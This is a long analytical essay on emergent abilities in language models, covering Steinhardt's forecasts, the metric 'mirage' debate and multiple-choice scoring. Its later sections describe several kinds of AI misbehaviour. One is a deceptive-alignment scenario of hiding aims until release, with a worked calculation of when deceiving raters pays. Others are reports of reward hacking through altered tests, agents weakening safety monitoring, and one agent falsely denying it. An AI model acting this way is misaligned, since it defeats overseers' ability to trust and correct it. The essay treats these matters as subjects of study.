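Few-shot learning is the ability to do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without further training. It appeared with GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Steinhardt's remaining case is grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to solve new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

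He dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. If the gaps between them keep shrinking, other trends should break more and more often, so he calls pure trend extrapolation a self-defeating way to predict the future. In a footnote he concedes that the list probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects, but he still expects a carefully chosen list to support his point, and he offers to bet on further phase transitions.

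The recency problem seriously weakens the claim that breaks are becoming more frequent. Researchers ran far more experiments in 2021 than in 1995, and people remember recent results in more detail, so the gaps between noted changes would shrink even if the true rate were constant. The quantity that grows also differs from case to case. With cheap storage and fast hardware, scale made a new approach worthwhile, but people still had to invent and adopt it. Grokking involves training a single network for longer. Developers want to foresee abilities that appear when the same kind of model gets bigger, and only few-shot learning closely resembles that.

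### The translation curve

Steinhardt's evidence for few-shot learning is a chart of translation quality measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of human translators. In the GPT-3 family, the score rises from 5 to 25 between models of about 100 million and 400 million parameters. These were the two smallest of the eight models OpenAI trained, so there is no data on the shape of the rise between them. The original paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes "a smooth trend of improvement with model capacity" for every language pair. Both descriptions can be fair, since Steinhardt picked out the steepest stretch and the paper describes the whole range.

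*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls the ability "surprising" and adds that few-shot learning was mostly absent in GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Steinhardt noticed that the size at which models learned to translate differed between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, and he attributed this to the training data or other factors. He thought the difference did not affect his basic point, that new abilities can appear without anyone designing them, but it matters a great deal for predicting the size at which an ability will appear.

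Even within one model family, the size at which a capability appears is not fixed. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) reports BLEU scores for GPT-3 and four smaller models. The researchers first asked each model to translate without examples. They then put the model's own translations, however poor, into a new prompt as examples.

| Direction | Examples in the prompt | Small | Medium | Large | XL | GPT-3 |
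|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | None | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 26.2 |
| English to French | Model's own translations | 1.4 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| French to English | None | 2.0 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| French to English | Model's own translations | 5.8 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

Someone who tested only English-to-French translation without examples would conclude that the ability appears between XL and GPT-3, a very wide gap in size, while someone who tested French to English would put it between small and medium. The medium model could translate into French to some extent, but it needed a better prompt, even though that prompt contained only the model's own output.

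Translation sometimes improves gradually with scale. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested how well models translate Manchu, a nearly extinct language, using reference material in the prompt. Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.27, 1.81, 3.05 and 6.31. The smallest model often failed to follow the instructions at all, so part of the rise comes from better instruction-following rather than better translation.

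### Evidence from other sciences

Steinhardt admits that four cases are few, so he also asked how common emergence is in other fields. In an appendix to the series, he collects examples from physics, economics, computer science and especially biology. DNA can encode a genome only because it is a long molecule, since a small one has too few possible states. Haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because its uptake follows a nonlinear curve that small molecules could not produce. A fruit fly's eyes have 16,000 cells, yet it sees barely well enough to detect objects. Steinhardt considers biology the field most similar to machine learning because evolution, like training, fits simple parts together in complicated ways. These examples changed his expectations about as much as the four cases combined.

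That seems to give Steinhardt's examples too much weight. He was looking for emergence when he chose them, and he did not count increases in scale that changed little. An elephant weighs about 200,000 times as much as a mouse, yet its heart, liver and muscles do much the same jobs. Without such cases, the list can show that emergence is widespread, but not how likely the next tenfold increase is to produce it. Several examples also compare different kinds of thing. DNA differs from a small molecule in chemistry as well as size, whereas a larger language model often has much the same design as its predecessor.

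### Engineering, Philosophy and thought experiments

If trends are unreliable, forecasters need another basis for their predictions. In the introduction to his series, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Steinhardt contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks of future AI, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers in this sense start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers consider the limiting case of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that resemble nothing in current ones, such as Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that maximises paperclip production. Steinhardt came from the Engineering side, but he concluded that engineers underrate thought experiments and philosophers underrate data.

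In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) proposes forecasting AI by combining several anchors, or classes of comparable things. Current AI systems are the obvious anchor, but they lack abilities that have yet to emerge. Comparing AI with humans suggests what is missing, such as using tools, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook, or carrying out plans over months. The third anchor is a thought experiment about what an ideal optimiser would do. Steinhardt says this would have correctly predicted that a system trained to produce probable text repeats common falsehoods, because nothing in its training rewards truth as such. He thinks thought experiments are good at finding large problems and poor at details.

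In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans only 0.3. If he cannot firmly reject a hypothesis from one of the three main anchors after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. One reader replied that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others. The objection is fair, and Steinhardt himself says the right weights vary with the question. The weights mainly show that he rejects relying almost entirely on either current systems or thought experiments.

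His most detailed thought experiment is deceptive alignment, which he examines in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022). In it, a model in training has aims of its own and cares about the long run. If it pursues those aims openly, training will change them, so it does best by behaving as its trainers want until they release it and pursuing its own aims afterwards. Steinhardt at first found this implausible because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and models were bad at both. Once he took emergence seriously, he could no longer dismiss it on those grounds. He still thought it unlikely to come true exactly as told, partly because it is unclear why a model would acquire such aims.

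Another reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for phase transitions came from Engineering. The reader argued that this evidence showed at most that such transitions are hard to predict, not that Philosophy predicts them better. Steinhardt answered that he wasn't claiming either side was better. He thought most ML researchers would give data 95% of the weight and philosophy 5%, and he recommended something closer to equal weights, though he himself gave them 70% and 30%. The objection still stands, because the failures of one method do not show that another would have succeeded, and Steinhardt offers few cases in which someone used a thought experiment to predict a new ability before anyone had seen it.

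He also argues that empirical findings often still hold after new properties emerge. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and this weakness persisted through every later change in how people build networks. From about 2016, they found that models with more pretraining needed fewer examples to learn a new task. Steinhardt points out that few-shot learning, his best example of a surprise, is the extreme end of that trend. A forecaster might therefore have predicted it by extending the trend, but most people were watching other trends.

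Steinhardt draws a parallel with the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and made discoveries that also held for complex organisms. One reader replied that these biologists already knew a great deal about humans and so knew what to look for. An alien who had seen only bacteria might infer that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

### Two principles for predicting an ability

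Steinhardt uses the first nuclear reactor to show the difference between expecting surprises and predicting a particular one. Enrico Fermi built the reactor in Chicago from 57 layers of uranium. He knew from theory and careful measurement that the reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57, and he had cadmium rods ready to absorb neutrons and slow it. AI developers have no comparable theory or measurement. Steinhardt adds in a footnote to *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* that emergence does not justify arbitrary predictions, and that one needs a reason to expect a particular ability.

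*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* offers two principles for finding such reasons. One is that if current models lack an ability that would lower training loss, later models will probably have it. Scaling laws imply that the loss will keep falling, and models can lower it by gaining new abilities.

In-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, fits this principle well. If a text lists English words, each followed by its French translation, a model that recognises the pattern can better predict the next French word, so the ability lowers the loss. Arithmetic fits too, because some of the training text contains sums. But Steinhardt applied the principle to these abilities after they had appeared, and almost any skill that people use in writing would pass the same test. The principle does not specify the order in which skills will appear or the scale at which each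 will do so. He also mentions that the principle could fail if the loss stops falling, if other abilities account for the whole fall, or if the network has too few layers for the computation.

Steinhardt concedes that the loss principle does not clearly predict chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. In charts he takes from Wei and colleagues, this made smaller models perform worse and helped only very large ones. He explains the pattern with his other principle, that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. Answering at once is a simple heuristic, while reasoning in steps is a complex one that fails if the model keeps making mistakes along the way.

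A simplified calculation shows how this can make an ability appear. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model that answers immediately is right 15% of the time. If each written step is correct with probability s, and one mistake ruins the answer, reasoning succeeds with probability s^5. That is 8% when s = 0.6 and 59% when s = 0.9. Reasoning becomes the better method when s passes about 0.68. A user who always chooses the better method would see a score of 15% until that point and a steep rise after it, even though s improved smoothly.

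To use this principle in advance, a forecaster has to think of the complex heuristic before it starts to outperform simpler ones. Before anyone had tried chain-of-thought prompts, a chart of direct answers would not have shown what the larger models could do. Steinhardt notes that people made the switch to chain-of-thought by learning to phrase their questions differently. The date the ability appeared therefore depended partly on when someone thought to ask for it.

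Developers have since trained models to reason before answering, and the size at which reasoning helps has fallen. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) compares reasoning and direct-answer versions of two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In translation from English, the model with 4 billion parameters averaged 1.3 BLEU without reasoning and 21.7 with it. The model with 30 billion parameters went from 14.2 to 24.4, so the smaller model gained more.

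The size of that gain may be misleading. On Czech-to-English translation, the small direct-answer model scored only 0.45, while its reasoning counterpart scored 27. The low score looks more like a failure to give a usable answer than ignorance of Czech. The two versions were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning translated from English better than a 30-billion-parameter model without it. The rule that chain-of-thought helps only very large models fit the models of 2022 and the way they were trained, but it was a poor guide to later models.

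### When deception would pay

Steinhardt applies his principles to deception in models trained on human ratings of their outputs. He defines deception as misleading the rater, intentionally or not, instead of doing the task, because misleading the rater earns at least as much reward. He expected the complex heuristic of deceiving people to become more competitive with the simple one of answering honestly as models received more training on human ratings, held longer conversations and gained more ways to act.

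He then gives an example in which the switch is abrupt. Outputs receive ratings from 1 to 7. Honest work earns 6, deception that the rater misses earns 6.5, and deception that the rater catches earns 1. If deception succeeds with probability p, it pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed 5/5.5, or about 91%. At 90% success, deception earns 5.95 on average, so a model that maximises reward never attempts it. At 92% it earns 6.06, and the model always attempts it. A model below the threshold also leaves no record of how well it could deceive, so evaluators who wait for failed attempts might see none before the successful ones begin.

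In practice some raters and questions are easier to fool than others, so p varies from input to input. Suppose it is spread evenly over 10 percentage points on either side of its average. When the average is 80%, p is never above 91%, so the model is always honest. When the average is 85%, the model deceives on about 20% of inputs, and at 90% it deceives on about 45%. Deception now rises steeply with the average instead of switching on all at once. As with the plants in a frost, this steep rise happens without any collective transition.

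The threshold depends on the assumed rewards. If undetected deception earned 7, the threshold would be 83%, and if it earned 6.1, the threshold would be 98%. The calculation also assumes that training finds the most rewarding behaviour. A model that never tries to deceive gets no reward for doing so, and might stay honest well past 91%. The example explains well how deception could appear suddenly, but nobody could use it to predict when that would happen without knowing the real rewards and the success rate.

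Steinhardt estimated a more than 50% chance that deception and long-term planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models, meaning that the models would earn a high reward in a way their designers did not intend. He cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that reward hacking sometimes appears suddenly as models grow, and Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that it follows smooth scaling laws.

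### The predictions against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Steinhardt's most easily checked forecasts come from *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), which describes a hypothetical language model of 2030. The mathematical ability of Google's Minerva model had surprised him and many of the forecasters in a contest he had commissioned. He blamed such surprises on the habit of adding whatever improvement feels reasonable to the current state of the art. He proposed instead to measure the past rate of progress and extend it, adjusting for possible slowdowns or speedups.

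Steinhardt estimated how much work the 2030 model could do by extrapolating from GPT-3. The computation used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought, which he takes as 500 tokens a minute. That figure grows with the number of training tokens, and under the scaling law the best number of tokens grows with the square root of computation. Steinhardt projected that a training run in 2030 would use 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's, which multiplies the figure by about 180. After allowing for GPT-3's inefficient training and a coming shortage of text, he arrived at 1.8 million years, with the middle half of the possibilities between 400,000 and 10 million.

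*What will GPT-2030 look like?* predicts a model better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. It also quotes a forecasting site's median estimate that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level earlier than that, in July 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, so a gold medal does not settle whether a model would pass Steinhardt's own test, which is to prove more randomly chosen combinatorics theorems than the median member of a university department, and to prove them faster.

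The results for coding and hacking are harder to score, because "superhuman" depends on whom the model is compared with. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their software. Without a human score on the same tasks, that result doesn't show whether the model is superhuman at coding. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Finding flaws that human experts had missed is close to what Steinhardt predicted for hacking, at least in cryptography.

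Steinhardt expected models to write at five times the speed of human thought. According to a comment under *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 reached six times human speed shortly after its release and later slowed to about two and a half times. Speed depends partly on how many users share the hardware, so a forecaster has to predict companies' choices as well as technical progress. Steinhardt also guessed that the 2030 model would do the equivalent of several days of human work before it needed help. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

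Steinhardt made these forecasts by extending measured trends in abilities that models already had in 2023, a method he had called self-defeating the year before. The forecasts did well, and the clearest miss, the Olympiad date he quoted, was too late. One reader had warned him that the predicted abilities would come before 2030, because if the 2030 model would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model would already speed it up substantially.

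The predictions that relied on emergence are vaguer, but some have held up. Deceptive alignment seemed far-fetched in 2022 partly because it requires a model to be aware of its own situation. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This awareness is one part of the scenario Steinhardt described, but it does not show that the model has hidden aims.

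Reward hacking has also occurred. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had altered tests or scoring code to get higher scores. In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. If there is no such explanation, nobody can say whether the agent had crossed a threshold like the one in Steinhardt's example or made an ordinary mistake.

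## Jumps produced by the way a task is scored

Most AI researchers encountered Steinhardt's idea in a narrower form. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues applied it to abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and added that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. Within a year, another group argued that many of these abilities looked sudden only because of how researchers scored the answers.

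### The catalogue of 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly collected published results. Their main model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, ranging from 2 million to 540 billion parameters. They plotted each task's score against training computation and looked for scores that stayed near the level of random guessing over several model sizes and then climbed well above it. They called this pattern a phase transition.

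| Task | Model that first did it | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, where chain-of-thought begins to help | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
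| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The most striking of these is Word in Context, on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design and about eight times the computation.

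Wei and colleagues stressed that the sizes in the table are not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They also sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand into those that jumped, those that improved smoothly and those that no model could do, and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped.

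Three-digit addition became the standard example of such a jump. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to add two numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlighted how sharply accuracy rose with model size. Accuracy was about 1% or less up to roughly 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

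### One wrong token spoils the answer

Under exact matching, a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) based their objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* on this fact. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. As with the five-step reasoning problem, it gets all n tokens right with probability p^n. As Schaeffer et al. concede, independence is not strictly true, but the formula shows how exact matching can make steady gains in p look like a jump in the score.

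| Chance that each token is right (p) | Five-token answer fully right | Twenty-token answer fully right | Average number of wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

The last column falls in proportion to the error rate, while the two columns before it stay low for a long time and then rise sharply.

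The same calculation, run backwards, gives p for three-digit addition. Suppose for illustration that every sum has three tokens. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of p of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per doubling of model size, accuracy rises roughly three times as fast above 13 billion parameters as just below, but p rises more slowly, so it lacks the upward bend that made the example famous.

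Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each answer token falls as a power of model size. Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the probability of getting all five tokens of an answer right is e^(−5 × loss), which gives accuracies of 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Twenty-token answers follow the same curve, but a model must be a hundred times larger to reach each accuracy. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for model size, requiring a longer answer therefore moves the rise to the right without making it steeper. The rise also takes more than two tenfold increases in size, so exact matching alone does not produce a vertical step. The models measured must also be far apart in size, like the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

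Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 wrong, in which case its chart shows no ability. With 1,000 questions, the chance of getting them all wrong is about 1 in 23,000. Some of the tests behind the catalogue were much smaller, and one BIG-Bench task on logical arguments had only 32 questions. Other researchers later turned very fine-grained testing into a forecasting method.

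### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first returned to arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outside users query in March 2023. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the right one. This distance shrank steadily with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^n implies.

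In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance measures arithmetic badly. If the right sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, it is wrong by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. They also object that the chart based on extra questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The first point is fair, though edit distance can still show that a model is getting more digits right. The second is weaker, because a logarithmic axis is the natural one for checking p^n, and the chart's main purpose was to show that small models do not score zero. A more serious limitation is that there were only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the second largest, and almost any steady rise through four points looks smooth.

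For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench. If jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under every reasonable metric for scoring a task. The researchers used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. In a list Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The latter gives a point only if the model rates the right option highest.

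Schaeffer and colleagues then took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that a few jumps will appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has over 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million).

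The survey is less conclusive than it appears. The 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. Berti and colleagues consider the cut-off of 100 for the emergence score far too strict, and their example supports this, since four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5. They also count only three tasks in the LaMDA comparison, one of which showed no jump even under the original metric.

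In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in image models, which Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, attributes to vision researchers' use of less harsh metrics. The team trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the curve jumped. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Larger transformers were gradually better at single characters, but performance appeared to leap when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point. A third type of network gave the same result with handwritten digits. These experiments show that harsh scoring can turn gradual improvement into a jump, but not that it caused the jumps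 in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for the emergent abilities already reported in language models. They limited this claim to those reports and said that language models might still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps under gentler scores

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they compared LaMDA's scores with its loss on the right answers. Among the smaller models, the loss kept improving with size even while scores stayed near chance, which supports the scoring explanation. But on the three tasks with free-text answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei wrote that the loss on one of these tasks, transliteration from the phonetic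 alphabet, had a large kink that would be hard to predict.

He also pointed to tasks where performance jumps at the same model size under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit without being proportional to the error rate. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU rewards unbroken runs of matching words, so errors compound in it too. The translation curve that Steinhardt used has the same weakness.

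Later experiments give better evidence that some jumps are not produced by scoring. Du and colleagues (2024), as described by Berti and colleagues, tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The jumps remained when they used the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the facts, visible even in the loss.

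*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment in which small models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. The researchers trained many copies that differed only in their random seed, and these split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the split, they replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model changes, and still found two groups.

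According to Berti and colleagues, however, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using public results for 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. But if each model family jumps at a different size, pooling thousands of models hides these jumps, because the average over all families rises gradually, just as the number of trades in a city grows gradually with its population.

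*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, took the same position two years earlier in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* He said that jumps still occurred with continuous metrics, and even on tasks where the model has to make only one prediction.

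### Tasks that need every step right

A jump that disappears under a metric with partial credit may still matter to people who use the model. Quanta Magazine illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. Wei argues that a person who asks for 15 plus 23 wants only 38. Partial credit helps a researcher see whether a model is learning to add, but someone totaling an invoice needs the exact answer.

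In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near certainty over a short period. Barak accepts that many jumps in AI performance disappear when the metric changes, but denies that this makes them all a mirage, because real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, often consist of many steps that must all succeed.

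This matters more for longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. If the model has probability p of getting each step right, the number is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. On a 300-step job, the same improvement in p raises the chance of success from 5% to 74%. That change is real for whoever pays for the job, even though p itself did not jump.

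In tests, models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering. A forecaster who measured only the first step would have greatly overestimated accuracy on later steps.

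*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the formula to practical work, using METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord found that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. From this, Ord's model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that Claude reached 80% on 15-minute tasks.

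Ord later changed his mind and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 99% chance of success per step and the other half 90%. Average success is 63% at 10 steps and 47% at 20, well above the 39% that a single constant failure rate would give. The failure rate therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Zhao proposes running each task several times to separate differences in difficulty from a real fall in the rate. For five leading models in one METR dataset, this gave evidence against a falling rate, but only under assumptions that could not be verified from the data.

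### Smooth curves and advance predictions

Researchers disagree about whether a smooth rise in p can be extrapolated to predict when the score will take off. Koyejo told Quanta that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when. Wei would consider a smooth substitute metric very significant if it could be used to predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple choice. His own team had the loss curves for its six tasks and still could not use them to predict the jumps.

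Forecasting is difficult partly because exact matching magnifies errors in the estimate of p. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.90 and it turns out to be 0.95, the predicted accuracy on five-token answers is 59% and the actual accuracy is 77%. On twenty-token answers, the predicted accuracy is 12% and the actual accuracy is 36%, about three times as high.

The forecaster also needs to know which steps a task requires. This is easy for addition, but Barak points out that for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them, so a precise forecast of the loss is not enough. Wei writes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, while some abilities of a large model cannot be predicted even from a model trained with half its computation.

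### Multiple-choice questions

Under the p^n formula, a score cannot fall while p rises. Yet Wei cites tasks on which larger models did worse over several sizes before scores improved sharply. Scores on multiple-choice tests can follow this pattern even when models become steadily more confident in the right answer.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The lead author was the same Rylan Schaeffer who had written the mirage paper. The team followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark:

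1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The researchers ignore everything except the listed options and rescale the probabilities of those options to add up to 100%.
3. The model scores a point if the right answer has the largest share.

At each step they checked how closely the result for each question followed training computation. On a science exam called ARC Challenge, the raw probability of the right answer correlated with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, which takes the probabilities of the wrong answers into account, this held for only 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

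A made-up question with four options shows how this happens. The first four rows give the probability of each option before rescaling.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A (right answer) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of A among the four | 40% | 40% |
| Option with the largest share | A | B |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so its loss on that answer falls from 2.3 to 1.6. But it has also learned that B is a plausible answer, perhaps because B is a common misconception, and B's probability has risen even more. If this happens on 10 questions out of 100 and the other scores stay the same, accuracy falls by 10 points while the probability of the right answers rises. A still larger model that learns to give B a low probability will gain those points back, possibly all at once.

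Such changes do not average out over a long test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow, so such forecasts may be possible. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had reported that on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew and separated only at the size where accuracy rose.

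Averaging over questions can also hide changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. On some tasks, results on the hard questions got worse as models grew and later improved, while results on the easy ones improved, got worse and then improved again. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once results on the easy questions began to improve again.

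In the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo defined emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable, and offered smooth metrics as the answer to both problems. The multiple-choice results also show that these problems are separate. The paper's argument explains much of the sharpness, most convincingly for arithmetic and other tasks that require an exact answer, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can predict the scores. In the 2023 paper, replacing multiple-choice grade with the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but in the 2024 study the Brier score followed computation no better than the rescaled probabilities from which it is calculated. Predicting an exact-match score requires the error rate on that task and the number of steps that must all be right. Predicting a multiple-choice score also requires knowing how attractive the wrong answers will become. A scaling law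 for overall loss provides none of this information.

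## Abilities that form abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly

Some jumps in ability remain when researchers switch to smoother metrics, yet the overall loss of the same models falls smoothly. Both can be true if a model learns many separate skills, and each one forms abruptly but helps with only a small part of the text. Similarly, each kettle in a country is either on or off, but the total electricity demand from millions of kettles changes gradually.

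### A sum of small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, that a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the share of text that needs the kth quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), so a few quanta are needed often and many are needed rarely.

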